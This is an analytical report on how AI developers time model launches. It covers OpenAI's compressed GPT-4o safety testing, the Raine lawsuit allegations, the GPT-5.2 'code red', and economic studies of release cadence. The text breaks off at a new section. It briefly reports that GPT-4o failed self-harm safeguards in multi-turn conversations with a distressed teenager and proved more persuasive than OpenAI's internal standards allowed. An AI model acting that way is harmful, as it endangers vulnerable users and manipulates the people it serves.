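Much of what OpenAI showed was also months from release. That day, ChatGPT users, including free users, began getting GPT-4o for text and questions about pictures, and developers could start building on it. The new voice mode, which dominated the demonstration, was supposed to follow within weeks. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* noted in July that OpenAI had delayed it until the fall for more safety tests. A small group of paying users got it at the end of July and most of the rest in late September, more than four months after the livestream. Live video, which let the AI comment on what the camera showed, took seven months. Image generation, which OpenAI's launch page had included samples of, took more than ten.

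The blog post *GPT-4o My and Google I/O Day* focused mostly on OpenAI because "twice as fast, half the price, available right now" described something people could try. Google had announced new versions of nearly everything it made, plausibly including most of what OpenAI had demonstrated, but the blogger found its announcements hard to follow. The blogger couldn't yet tell which company had won the week.

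Splitting GPT-4o made the May 13 date easier to meet, because the text model had to be ready for release but the voice mode only had to be good enough to demonstrate on stage. OpenAI may have done this out of caution, since it could keep testing the riskier voice mode. The split is also consistent with OpenAI having chosen the date before the whole product was ready.

### One week of tests

The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI's leaders had set a May launch date for GPT-4o and that some of the safety team felt pressured to speed through a new set of tests to meet it. The paper's three sources asked not to be named because they feared retaliation. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began, and one source said, "We basically failed at the process."

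The tests were part of the first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and GPT-4o was the first big chance to apply it. The tests covered catastrophic risks such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Employees expected the model to pass, but many were dismayed that OpenAI was treating its new procedure as an afterthought.

A representative of the preparedness team, also speaking anonymously, confirmed to the Post that the tests took place in a single week. He said that was enough time to complete them, though the timing had been "squeezed" and "this was just not the best way to do it." He had anticipated the problem and in April went to company leaders, including Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. They agreed that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

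His team held dry runs in the weeks before the launch so that it could start testing as soon as the model arrived. It booked human evaluators in several cities for hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the company's Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to analyze the results.

These preparations make it harder to call OpenAI reckless, because a team that saw testing only as a formality would not have spent that much on evaluators. But the leaders had fixed the date and fitted the testing into the time that was left. Under the fallback plan, a bad result would have changed which model OpenAI launched, but the launch would still have gone ahead on May 13.

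OpenAI's spokeswoman, Lindsey Held, told the Post that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. She said OpenAI had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work and would allow more time in future. The representative recalled that his colleagues had concluded, "Let's not do it again."

The single week covered only the preparedness tests of the finished model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), outside testers looked for ways to misuse successive versions of the model from early March, two months before the launch, until late June, six weeks after it. Some of the later work presumably concerned features that OpenAI had not yet released. OpenAI published the card on August 8, nearly three months after people started using the model, so outsiders could not check the results while the launch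 was news.

In September 2024 The Wall Street Journal linked the launch to Google, which the Post's article had not done. Also citing unnamed sources, it reported that executives wanted to present GPT-4o before Google's conference and draw attention away from it, and that the safety staff had nine days for testing and worked very long hours. Axios' *OpenAI speeds ahead as it shifts to for-profit* (2024) summarized the Journal as finding that OpenAI released the model despite concerns that it was undertested and too risky, and judged that product teams seemed to be winning most of the internal arguments about speed.

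The Journal also reported that an analysis after the launch found GPT-4o more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standards allowed. In the system card, OpenAI rated the model's persuasiveness as a borderline "medium" risk. Its rule at the time allowed the release of models rated "medium" or below, so GPT-4o would have passed on the published rating. But if the Journal's sources are right, OpenAI might have learned before the launch that the model exceeded its internal standards if it had taken more time.

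### The allegation in *Raine v. OpenAI*

The claim that OpenAI had planned a different date for GPT-4o comes from a lawsuit. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT about suicide, and his parents sued OpenAI and Altman that August. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) alleges that Altman learned in the spring of 2024 that Google would unveil a new Gemini model on May 14. It also alleges that OpenAI had meant to release GPT-4o later that year, but that Altman moved the launch up to May 13 and personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time.

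The Los Angeles Times (2025) and other outlets reported the changed date as the family's allegation. In the complaint, the Raines' lawyers made these allegations "upon information and belief", the usual phrase for things a plaintiff expects to prove but doesn't know firsthand. They didn't give the original date or cite a document or witness for the change. They also accused unnamed investors of pressing OpenAI to hurry for "financial and/or competitive objectives", which suggests that they didn't yet know who had made the decision or why.

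The lawyers' account tends to go further than the Post's article, its source, where the two can be compared. The lawyers wrote that OpenAI had compressed "months of planned safety evaluation" into a week, but the article in the Sun Journal gives no planned length. They also wrote that the rushed launch triggered an exodus of safety researchers, beginning with Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who resigned the next day. But Sutskever had been absent from the company since Altman's return as chief executive in November 2023. They cited William Saunders, a former research engineer, who spoke of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates. Saunders had left in February 2024, so he was describing earlier launches.

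The central allegation could still be true despite these stretches. The timing in the Post's account fits it reasonably well, since the preparedness team knew by April that the schedule would be tight, and Google's date was public by then. But the timing would also fit if the company had aimed for mid-May all along and its model arrived late, which would have shortened the testing without anyone moving the launch.

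Even if Altman did move the date, much more would be needed to connect that decision to Adam Raine's death. The tests that OpenAI compressed into a week covered catastrophic misuse, not how the model talked to a distressed teenager over several months. Raine's lawyers had a stronger argument about the method of testing. In the GPT-5 system card, published in August 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-4o had a perfect score on self-harm instructions when testers sent one harmful message at a time, but only 73.5% in conversations with several turns. Another month of single-message tests would have produced another perfect score, so more time would have helped only if OpenAI had used it to design a more realistic test.

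The lawyers also blamed the hurry for contradictions in the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave. ChatGPT was supposed to refuse requests about self-harm but also to "assume best intentions". The link to the hurry is an inference, and even if the first draft was rushed, OpenAI could have rewritten the rules in the eleven months between the launch and Adam's death.

OpenAI has contested the case mainly on causation. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reported that, in a filing of November 25, 2025, the company called the death a tragedy but said ChatGPT had not caused it and had told the teenager to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI could win on those grounds without the court deciding why the company launched GPT-4o on May 13.

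The table sorts the main statements about GPT-4o by how well the evidence supports them.

| Statement about the GPT-4o launch | Standing |
|---|---|
| The preparedness tests took one week, and the timing was squeezed | Admitted by an OpenAI representative |
| Leaders agreed in April on a fallback model in case of alarming results | Stated by the same representative |
| OpenAI invited staff to the party before the tests began | Reported by the Post |
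| Executives wanted to launch before Google's conference | Reported by the Journal from unnamed sources |
| OpenAI cut corners on safety | Denied by OpenAI's spokeswoman |
| OpenAI had planned a later date, and Altman moved it up | Alleged in court |
| Altman overruled staff who asked for more time | Alleged in court |

The *Raine* case is now part of a larger proceeding. In early February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court granted a petition to coordinate 12 suits against OpenAI and put them on hold until a trial judge was assigned, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The coordination order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), lists *Raine* among them. Under coordination, one judge handles pretrial steps for all the cases, including disputes over evidence. Tech Justice Law Project, one of the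 groups representing the Raines, says in its *Case Update* that the cases share the question of whether GPT-4o was a defective product.

Newer suits repeat the allegation about testing. The *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed in June on behalf of a mother, alleges that Altman feared OpenAI was falling behind, overruled his safety team and compressed months of testing into one week. It cites the remark about the launch party that the Post had published two years earlier and attributes it to an OpenAI employee, although the Post had described the speaker only as a person familiar with the matter.

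On October 14, 2026, lawyers filed four more private suits in San Francisco, which they expected to join the coordinated proceeding, and eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI separately. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found long identical passages in the states' complaints, which came from the same outside counsel. The states' charge that OpenAI hurried from one model to the next without enough testing therefore counts as one accusation rather than eight. No testimony about how OpenAI chose May 13 appears to have become public, and the court doesn't seem to have set a trial date for *Raine*. If the case goes forward, the plaintiffs can demand the launch calendars and messages from the spring of 2024, which would probably show whether OpenAI had an earlier plan.

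### Gemini 3 and the code red

A journalist with sources inside the company, not an opponent in court, reported before the launch of GPT-5.2 that its date had changed.

Google released Gemini 3 Pro on November 18, 2025, and it did very well in rankings. On December 1, Altman sent OpenAI's staff a memo declaring a "code red". According to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in Keegan's *OpenAI races to release updated ChatGPT in response to Gemini*, Altman told teams to pause work on the Sora video app and on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most mental work, and to concentrate on ChatGPT. He was reportedly worried that OpenAI could not pay for the $1.4 trillion in deals it had signed unless ChatGPT, its main product, stayed popular.

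The memo was more about ChatGPT's quality than any launch. A reader's notes on another Journal article, *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, quote a passage about the "user signals" that Altman mentioned in the memo. These are records of which of two answers people preferred when ChatGPT showed them both, which it did millions of times a day. According to the Journal, GPT-4o owed much of its popularity to training on these signals, although they did little for its scores in science or reasoning. Such training can make the next versions more appealing, but it would not get a finished model to customers any sooner.

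Later that week The Verge reported that OpenAI had moved the launch of GPT-5.2 from later in December to December 9 because of pressure from competitors. Its reporter cited sources familiar with OpenAI's plans, who also said the model was ready, according to the extract reproduced in Briefly's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 'code red' response to Google is coming next week*. The reporter added that the date might still slip because of development problems, a shortage of servers, or a rival's announcement.

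OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on Thursday, December 11, two days after the date in the report. A source who was that close about the new date probably had access to the schedule, which makes their claim about the old date more believable. But the account comes from one outlet, and "later in December" is vague. OpenAI had finished its series of launches on December 20 the year before, and few companies release an important product in Christmas week, so the original date was probably before then. A move from Friday, December 19 would have brought the launch forward by eight days, and a move from the 15th or 16th by four or five.

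The Journal also reported that some OpenAI staff had wanted more time before the launch. They may have wanted it for more training, more testing, or to make the model better to use. Only a request for more testing would bear directly on claim (c), that a firm cut work or testing to make a date.

### What OpenAI's denial covers

On launch day, reporters asked Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, whether GPT-5.2 was a response to Google. Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, quotes her as saying that the code red "helps" OpenAI release the model but is "not the reason it is coming out this week in particular". She said the model had "been in the works for a while". Other executives said selected customers, including the legal AI company Harvey and the note-taking app Notion, had been testing it for "several weeks".

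Most of this is compatible with The Verge's report. GPT-5.2 could have taken many months to build, spent several weeks with customers, and still come out a week earlier than OpenAI had planned. The customer tests make the reported change easier to believe, because OpenAI could hardly have brought the launch forward if it had only just finished the model on December 1, whereas it could release a model that outsiders had been trying since November whenever managers thought it was ready.

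Kahn concluded that OpenAI had completed the model before the code red. The dates support this, because the memo went out only ten days before the launch and customers had been testing the model for "several weeks". The tests may also have started before Google released Gemini 3 Pro on November 18, but this is less certain, since three weeks before the launch was November 20 and four weeks before was November 13. The customers may have had an earlier snapshot than the one OpenAI released, so their tests show that most of the work was done but not that the final version existed.

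The accounts conflict over why the model came out that week. The Verge's sources said that OpenAI had moved the date because of competitors. Simo said that the code red was not the reason, and she told reporters not to see GPT-5.2 as a direct response to Gemini 3. They would have taken her to mean that Google had not affected the schedule. Her statement about the code red is literally compatible with the sources' account if OpenAI moved the date because of Gemini 3 before Altman wrote his memo, or for the same reason as the memo but separately from it, though that reading is probably too generous.

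Simo had an obvious interest in saying so. Admitting that OpenAI had hurried the model out would have invited questions about what it skipped, and the company was facing several lawsuits over ChatGPT, including one filed that same day. The Verge's sources had motives too, perhaps including a wish to reassure people that an answer to Google was coming. But Simo did not say that December 11 had always been the date, which would have been a much simpler denial if it were true. Her not saying it slightly supports The Verge's account.

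Simo conceded that the code red "helps" and said it had brought more resources to ChatGPT. Those resources may explain how OpenAI could launch sooner without dropping any tests. A launch needs engineers and many chips to answer customers' questions, and putting off other products frees both. The Verge's reporter had named server capacity as a possible cause of delay.

Some staff wanted more time, which is harder to reconcile with the claim that the model was ready, but people on the same project can disagree about readiness. Managers may have thought it good enough to compete with Gemini 3, while some of the people building it saw faults they wanted to fix. Altman had reportedly told staff that OpenAI's next reasoning model was ahead of Gemini 3 in internal tests. In the published results, GPT-5.2 matched or beat human experts on 70.9% of the professional tasks in GDPval, a benchmark made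 by OpenAI, against 53.3% for Gemini 3 Pro. With results like these and customers tempted to leave, OpenAI had good commercial reasons not to delay the release to polish the model further.

### Testing time at OpenAI more generally

GPT-4o's compressed week of testing appears not to have been an exception, although OpenAI had suggested it was when it promised to allow more time. In April 2025, the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the testing, reported that OpenAI's staff and outside testers had recently been given only days to assess new models, compared with months in the past. GPT-4's testers had six months, and one of them said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. Some testers of o3, the reasoning model OpenAI released later that April, had less than a week. The sources attributed the shorter testing times to competition.

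OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them. This reasonably explains some of the reduction, since a computer can run in hours a set of questions that would take people weeks. It doesn't apply to the weeks a skilled person might spend exploring a model without knowing what to look for, and the GPT-4 tester's remark suggests that such work sometimes finds things. The number of days is therefore an imperfect measure of how thorough the testing was, but the report is hard to reconcile with the promise of more time.

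If OpenAI's testing periods were shrinking from one model to the next, whether or not a rival had an event that week, then Google's conference can't be the main cause of GPT-4o's single week of testing. General pressure to release often would be a better explanation. That pressure could come from rivals, as the newspaper's sources believed, or from OpenAI's own wish for revenue.

No comparable information has come out about how long OpenAI tested GPT-5.2. Simo told reporters that the company releases models only when it is "confident that the safety protocols have been followed", but gave no length of time. OpenAI did publish safety results on launch day, which it had not done for GPT-4o. GPT-5.2 may also have needed less new testing, because it updated an existing family of models, while GPT-4o had new ways of listening and speaking.

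### How far each case supports the four claims

OpenAI very probably chose May 13 for GPT-4o's launch because of Google (claim (a)). The Journal reported that motive, the date of Google's conference was public, and launching the day before fits the motive. The evidence that OpenAI moved the launch from a later date (claim (b)) is much weaker, because the only account of a later planned date comes from people suing the company, though they may turn out to be right.

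Whether GPT-4o supports claim (c) depends on what counts as cutting testing. OpenAI's representative considered the week long enough to complete the tests, but he acknowledged that the timing had been squeezed, and his team had warned the Safety Advisory Group to expect little time to review the results. He and the spokeswoman both denied that the company skipped any tests. So OpenAI cut the time for testing and review to make the date, but nobody has shown that it cut the tests themselves. The publicity reading still doesn't fully explain the launch, because the model wasn't finished when the leaders set the date. The team was still waiting for the final version a few weeks before the launch.

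GPT-5.2 is close to the reverse. The evidence for (b) is fairly good, because a report from before the launch was nearly right about the new date and the denial did not quite contradict it. The date probably moved by only about a week. OpenAI was trying to shorten the time in which Google had the better model, so any early date would do. No rival had an event on December 9 or 11, so the move was not counter-programming in the narrow sense. Claim (a) is therefore true only in the loose sense that managers were thinking about Google when they chose the week. The only evidence for (c) is the report that some staff wanted more time.

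Neither launch gives much support to claim (d), that rivalry sets the release cadence. OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, GPT-5.1 on November 12 and GPT-5.2 on December 11, so the interval between models fell from 97 days to 29. If GPT-5.2 had launched on December 19, the second interval would have been 37 days, still far shorter than the first. Most of the acceleration was already planned before Google released Gemini 3 Pro. The code red may have affected later releases more than this one, because it moved people and chips to ChatGPT. OpenAI put off other projects to free them, and those projects presumably came out later as a result.

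## What a launch lead is worth

Rivalry can set the pace of releases only if a firm that releases late loses enough money to make hurrying worthwhile. The launch day matters beyond publicity only if it affects the model's later earnings. The best data on both points come from Zhang and colleagues, who tracked 358 model versions from 41 developers on OpenRouter weekly from February 2024 to October 2026.

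A buyer on OpenRouter can change models by editing one string in a program, and pays the developer's posted price plus a small fee. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt most of the weekly usage figures from archived copies of the site's rankings, multiplied them by the posted prices, and calculated each version's share of all paid revenue. A version is a fixed set of trained weights that doesn't wear out, so if it loses share while its price and service stay the same, customers have probably found something better.

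### How fast customers leave

Zhang and colleagues measured the decline in each model's revenue share starting four weeks after launch, to give customers time to adopt it. The median frontier version lost half its share over the next twelve weeks, three quarters within twenty weeks, and 96% within a year. At that rate, a model with 10% of market revenue four weeks after launch would have 5% at week 16 and 0.4% at week 56.

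Revenue in dollars fell much less. Among frontier versions still on sale after a year, the median one earned only 8% less than it had a month after launch, because spending on OpenRouter had grown about twelvefold. But that spending grew faster than the largest developers' total revenue. If it had grown only as fast, the drop would have been 67% to 78%.

How quickly a model version loses share also depends on what customers use it for. In programming, which makes up half of the traffic that OpenRouter classifies, a frontier version's share halves in nine weeks. In role-play it takes seven months, and in translation the share does not measurably decline. A firm that sells mainly to programmers therefore has the most to lose from a late release.

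To find out which versions gained the lost share, Zhang and colleagues had to separate losses caused by better alternatives from losses caused by a version's own declining appeal. They compared each version with a group of others at least 26 weeks old whose prices had not changed, and assumed that the group's appeal stayed constant. Any fall in the group's share then measured how much the alternatives had improved, and the researchers could divide the loss among the versions that had gained.

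Newer models from rivals took 84% of the lost share. The developer's own newer models took 10% to 14%, or about a third if customers tend to stay with one developer, and price changes accounted for almost none of it. The 84% is uncertain because it comes from only 28 versions, with a margin of error from 63% to more than 100%, and it drops to 53% if the comparison group includes only versions at least a year old. It is safer to say that rivals took most of the lost share. A developer's new model can also quickly take share from its older one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had more than 80% of paid revenue in early 2025 and lost three quarters of that share within four weeks of the release of Anthropic's next model.

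Developers rarely cut the price of a model already on sale, so a firm that wants to win customers back usually has to release something new. Anthropic and OpenAI did this in September 2026 by launching cheaper models.

OpenRouter's customers are the ones most likely to switch to a rival's model. They are mostly application developers who want that option, and by 2026 they were chiefly building coding agents and general-purpose agents. The data exclude large companies with negotiated contracts, which probably change models more slowly because they have to retest their software each time. The data also exclude the AI firms' own apps, where the firm usually moves everyone to a new model at release, so the old model loses its users at once but the firm keeps them. OpenRouter's figures therefore probably overstate how quickly rivals take customers from OpenAI or Anthropic across their whole business.

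### The effect of a single rival launch

Zhang and colleagues also tracked existing versions each time another developer released a model that was at least nearly as capable. Over the next twelve weeks, an existing version's share of usage fell by an average of 0.84 log points (differences in natural logarithms), which means it kept e<sup>−0.84</sup>, or 43%, of its share.

The loss of the other 57% should not be attributed to one launch. A frontier version loses about 0.07 log points of share in an average week, which also comes to 0.84 over twelve weeks. Shares were already falling by about 0.05 log points a week before the rival's release, and they fell about as much after a mediocre rival model as after a very good one.

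Comparable models appeared so often that the weeks after one launch were also the weeks before the next. Zhang and colleagues found only three periods in the dataset in which no frontier version had a comparable rival release within two weeks, far too few to show what happens when nobody launches. They concluded that this method cannot isolate the effect of a single launch, and relied instead on their calculation of who gained the lost share.

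So these data can't show whether a model loses customers faster when a rival launches on the same day. They couldn't show this even in principle for the best-known case, because OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 without general access for developers, so OpenRouter users couldn't switch to it at launch.

### A month ahead and a day ahead

An estimate of how much customers care about capability gives a rough value for a lead. Zhang and colleagues put all the models on one capability scale, measured in standard deviations. The frontier rises by about 1.03 standard deviations a year. Moving up the scale by *x* multiplies a model's odds of being chosen by e<sup>2.74*x*</sup>.

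In the last quarter with complete data, three developers led the market, and Zhang and colleagues treated each as having a 27% share. If one of them got 0.3 standard deviations ahead, which is about three and a half months of progress, its share would rise to 46%. By the same formula, a lead of one month of progress would raise its share to about 32%, and a lead of one day would raise it by less than 0.2 percentage points.

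Even these gains assume that customers have had time to react, and customers react slowly. Zhang and colleagues estimated that about 12% of buyers reconsider their choice in a given week, or a little under 2% a day. If two equally good models came out half an hour apart, fewer than one buyer in two thousand would choose while only the first was on sale, and that buyer could switch later.

Some customers are much quicker than this average. When a new frontier version entered an application's ten most-used models, it typically did so within a week of reaching OpenRouter, and in coding applications it typically did so in the same week. Those customers may well follow launch-day news, but a programmer who tries new models on the day they come out can easily try two.

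A lead of some months is valuable partly because it lasts. After a release that moved a developer well ahead, the developer's advantage over the leading group fell from 0.51 standard deviations to 0.33 after six months and 0.20 after a year. Each version loses its value within months, but the developer keeps much of what it learned from building that version and uses it in the next.

### When to release and when to wait

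A release costs money for testing, safety work and setting up the servers, so it doesn't pay to release every small improvement. Zhang and colleagues began with a firm whose rivals stand still. It should release when its unreleased improvement, Δ, satisfies

*g* *G*′(Δ) / *r* = *G*(Δ) − *rF*,

where *g* is the speed at which the firm's technology improves, *G*(Δ) is the extra profit per year that the improvement would bring, *G*′ is how fast that profit rises with further improvement, *r* is the interest rate and *F* is the cost of a release. The left side is what the firm gains by waiting a little longer and releasing something better. The right side is the profit it gives up in the meantime, less the interest it saves by paying the cost later. When a release costs more, the firm waits longer. More thorough testing would therefore slow the cadence even if no rival existed.

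They then added a rival. Two identical developers compete with each other and with models that anyone can download and run. The frontier moves forward at a steady pace, and the game proceeds month by month:

1. Each firm knows how many months its current model, and its rival's, have fallen behind the frontier.
2. Both firms decide at the same moment whether to release a new model or wait.
3. A firm that releases pays the fixed cost and catches up with the frontier. A firm that waits pays nothing and falls another month behind.
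4. Customers choose between the models by capability, and each firm collects its profit for the month.

A strategy in this game is a rule for when to release, given how far each firm is from the frontier. Zhang and colleagues had a computer find the best rule for one firm, then the best reply for the other, and repeat this until neither rule changed. The result is an equilibrium, in which neither firm can do better by changing its own rule. The last column of the table shows what the firms would do if they formed a cartel and maximized their joint profit.

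| Cost of a release, as a share of the market's annual revenue | Releases per firm per year | Typical wait after the rival's release | Releases per firm per year in a cartel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 6 | 1 month | 4 |
| 0.6% to 0.8% | 4 | 2 months | 3 |
| 1% to 3% | No stable solution | None | 1.5 to 2 |
| 4% | 1.5 | 6 months | 1.3 |
| 6% | 1.2 | 5 months | 1.1 |

Wherever there was a stable solution, the firms took turns in the lead and never released in the same month. They did so because a firm gains more market share by being ahead than it loses by being behind. When three firms are level, each has 27% of the market. One that moves 0.3 standard deviations ahead gets 46%, and one that falls equally far behind gets 14%. A firm that spends half its time in each position averages 30%, more than the 27% it would get by staying level. Firms that release together miss the most profitable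 part of the cycle, when a firm's model is new and its rival's is old.

The cartel column gives a rough measure of claim (d), that rivalry sets the release cadence. Competition raises the number of releases from four a year to six at the lowest release cost, but makes little difference at the highest. Even firms that shared their profits would release several times a year if releases were cheap, because better models win customers from the free alternatives. But in this game the frontier advances at the same speed whatever the firms do. If rivalry also makes them spend more on research, as it probably does, the comparison understates its effect.

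Zhang and colleagues also calculated that a planner who counted customers' gains as well as firms' profits would release more often than the competing firms at every cost level. This does not settle whether the real pace is too slow, because the calculation leaves out any harm from models that firms tested too little.

### What the game implies about same-day launches

Taken literally, the game's main prediction is wrong, since Anthropic and OpenAI both released models in February, September and November 2026. Each firm in the game sells one model, but the real firms have several product lines and may lead in one while trailing in another. Each firm in the game also knows exactly how far along its rival is. Without that knowledge, two firms that would prefer to take turns will sometimes launch at the same time by accident.

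The game also moves in monthly steps, so launches on the 1st and the 28th of a month count as simultaneous, and a firm can't answer a rival within a week, even though Anthropic's frontier releases typically came a week after someone else's. Zhang and colleagues put the real cost of a release between a few tenths of a percent and a few percent of annual revenue, and the range of costs with no stable solution lies in the middle of that estimate. Within that range, each firm's best plan keeps changing in response to the other's, so the game makes no definite prediction about when they would release.

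The game also leaves out reporters, investors and publicity. Its customers know how good each model is and choose accordingly, so a firm gains nothing by launching beside a rival. If real firms deliberately pick the same day, they must want something other than to win customers on quality, and attention is the obvious candidate. But the game can't show that any particular same-day launch was deliberate, and the launches since 2023 are about as close together as they would be by chance.

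### Early releases of open models

Evidence on attention comes from open models, which anyone can download and modify. When a popular one comes out, many people publish adapted versions on the website Hugging Face. *Racing to Release* (Liu, Kang and Yang, 2026) studied 66,935 of these versions, built on 805 models from 2024, and measured recognition by the number of likes each had received.

Derivatives released later got fewer likes. Each day of delay after the original model's release was associated with about 0.1% fewer likes, or about 3% fewer for a month's delay. Derivatives also got 4% to 5% fewer likes when the number of competing derivatives that week doubled. Both results held in most months when Liu and colleagues analyzed each month separately, although the effect of competition was less consistent than that of delay.

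Part of the penalty for delay may be an artifact of when Liu and colleagues counted likes. They collected all the counts on a single day, February 3, 2026, so a derivative released ten months late also had ten months less to gather likes. They compared derivatives with similar numbers of downloads, which partly corrects for this but also hides any benefit an early release gets from extra downloads. Likes also aren't revenue, and a hobbyist's adaptation costs far less to make than a frontier model.

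With those reservations, the study supports the OpenRouter finding that a lead of weeks or months helps but a lead of one day makes almost no difference. The crowding result also counts slightly against counter-programming, since a crowded week was a bad time to launch on Hugging Face. However, crowding is a greater risk for an unknown developer than for OpenAI, because reporters will cover OpenAI's launch anyway.

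Liu and colleagues took their approach from Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein's research on structural biology, which found that scientists racing to be first finished the most promising projects faster and at lower quality. A similar effect in AI would be relevant to claim (c), that firms cut work or testing to make a date. But Liu and colleagues had no measure of the derivatives' technical quality or safety, so they couldn't test for it.

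### Why film studios keep apart

Film studios have faced a similar choice for much longer. IPdigIT's *Strategic timing of movie releases* (2015) explained that since *Jaws* in 1975 and *Star Wars* in 1977, studios have increasingly opened their biggest films in summer, when children are out of school. Every studio wants the best weekends without a similar film opening at the same time.

Robert Krider and Charles Weinberg (1998) modeled two films competing for one season. They found that both may open at the start, or one may wait, depending on how quickly each film's audience shrinks. If one waits, it is generally the weaker film. Belleflamme and Paolini (2018) also let studios choose how much to spend on making a film attractive. They again found that either both films open at the peak or one holds back, and that the studio that spends more gets the better date. In data on more than 1,500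 American films, those with bigger budgets did open closer to the peaks.

Film studios seem to avoid each other's releases. Two films starring Leonardo DiCaprio were due to open on the same day at Christmas 2002, until Miramax moved *Gangs of New York* to avoid DreamWorks' film. In *Strategic Microscheduling of Movies*, Dürr, Engelstätter and Ward (2017) compared the American release calendar with what chance would produce, much as one can for AI launches, and found fewer weeks with six or more new films than expected. A film was more likely to move if it faced good films in the same genre or by the same director. Dürr and colleagues estimated that moving raised a film's revenue by about $6 million, or 6.5%.

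Models on OpenRouter are closer substitutes than most films, since a customer can switch between them by changing a line of code. AI firms don't appear to space their launches further apart than studios do, although by the studios' logic they should. Several differences between the industries could explain this.

The most important difference between films and AI models is how much of their revenue comes at the start. *Seasonality and Competition in Time* (Einav, 2002) reports that the average film takes almost 40% of its box office revenue in the first week. For AI models, Zhang and colleagues calculated that in a market that isn't growing, a typical frontier version's lifetime revenue equals about 21 weeks of sales at the level it reaches a month after launch. Even if customers adopted it immediately, the first week would bring in only about 5% of the total, and less in a growing market.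 An AI firm that shares a launch day with a rival therefore risks very little of its model's revenue, unlike a studio that shares a film's opening weekend.

Waiting also costs an AI firm more than it costs a film studio. Apart from seasonal effects, a film is usually worth about as much two weeks later, but a delayed AI model goes on sale against newer competitors. If avoiding a rival brought an AI firm the same 6.5% gain that it brings a studio, that would cover a delay of only about nine days in a market that isn't growing. A firm whose older model is still selling well could wait longer. Studios can move a film by several weeks to find an open weekend, but an AI firm that did this would often lose more than it gained.

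Studios can also avoid each other's release dates more easily than AI firms can. Einav found in the same 2002 paper that studios announce a specific date five to six months ahead on average, and then often change it in response to competitors. AI firms usually reveal the date on the day or a few days before, so a rival that wanted to avoid it would have to rely on leaks. Cinemas may also help keep films apart. *At the Movies*, a theoretical paper on film distribution, argues that when cinema owners share in the revenue from every film they show, they have a reason to care if one film takes customers from another. AI has no equivalent with much say over launch dates.

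Finally, a firm that expects to outperform a rival may want to be compared with it. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI's coding benchmark score looked better beside Anthropic's. A film studio, by contrast, gains little from having critics review its film next to a rival's, because people choose films by taste and may see both on different weekends.

Film studios sometimes get their timing wrong despite their experience. *Not All Rivals Look Alike* (Einav, 2010) estimated that they release too many films on big holiday weekends and would earn more by moving some of them by a week or two. Einav's earlier paper suggests one reason is that studios use past ticket sales to judge how many people want to go to the cinema, but those sales are high on holidays partly because the best films open then. AI firms have had only a few years to learn what a launch date is worth, so even a deliberate same-day launch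 isn't good evidence that such launches benefit the firm.

### Announcing a product before it is ready

Announcing a product can affect sales before its release. *Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986) studies products that are more useful when more people have compatible ones. The first customers to switch to a new technology are at the greatest disadvantage because few others use it yet, so people may stay with an old technology even when a better one exists. In such a market, it helps to announce a new product before more customers commit to the old one.

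An established firm can also announce its next product early to defend itself. Mukherjee, in *Product Introduction Strategies in the Age of Social Media*, describes firms that do this to avoid losing users to a superior new competitor. The product may turn out to be vaporware, arriving very late or never, and Mukherjee argues that this hurts the firm because customers and the media are watching.

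OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o fits this pattern in part. By demonstrating a voice mode that was still months from release, OpenAI gave anyone thinking of switching to Google that week a reason to wait. The delay drew complaints, but they probably did OpenAI little harm, since its subscribers could leave at any time and it has kept growing.

Early announcements should matter least on OpenRouter, where a buyer who chooses the wrong model loses almost nothing and can switch back the next day. They should matter most to a large company about to sign a year-long contract. The announcement has to come before that company signs, so the week of a launch could matter, but the hour rarely would, because companies don't sign large contracts on the afternoon of a launch.

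### Frequent releases and the exact day

A leading developer that stopped releasing models while its rivals continued would lose about 87% of its share within a year, based on demand estimates by Zhang and colleagues. If all developers of closed models stopped together, each would still lose about 41% to models that anyone can download, assuming those kept improving at the same speed. An agreement to pause would therefore roughly halve the loss, which helps explain why executives call for a joint slowdown but rarely offer to slow down alone.

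The cost of training adds to the pressure. Zhang and colleagues calculated that a version pays for itself only if its annualized revenue reaches about three times its development cost within a month of launch. Many versions probably don't have to pay for themselves, because a developer can build several from one pretrained model and reuse the research in later ones. But this reuse also rewards a steady series of releases more than any single one. The incentive is large enough to make claim (d) plausible, at least for firms that sell to programmers, although the comparison with a cartel suggests that firms would release often even without a rival to beat.

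The exact launch day is worth very little in direct sales. If a version earns $1 billion over its life in a market that isn't growing, one day of sales is worth at most about $7 million, and less in the first weeks, while customers are still adopting it. A firm that holds a finished model overnight to launch on a better date therefore comes out ahead if the extra attention raises the model's lifetime revenue by only 0.7%. The firm may also care about investors and recruits, who don't appear in sales figures.

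No one knows whether a well-chosen date brings in even that much. OpenRouter now publishes daily usage figures for its top fifty models, so researchers could compare usage in the first weeks after launch between models released alongside a rival's and equally capable models released alone.

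## How long finished models wait, and what holds them back

Holding a finished model overnight costs its developer almost nothing, but holding it for months can cost much of what the model would have earned, because it then competes with newer models. If readiness alone set launch dates, firms would release each model soon after it finished training and passed its tests. Developers have published enough dates to check this for a handful of models.

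### From the end of training to release

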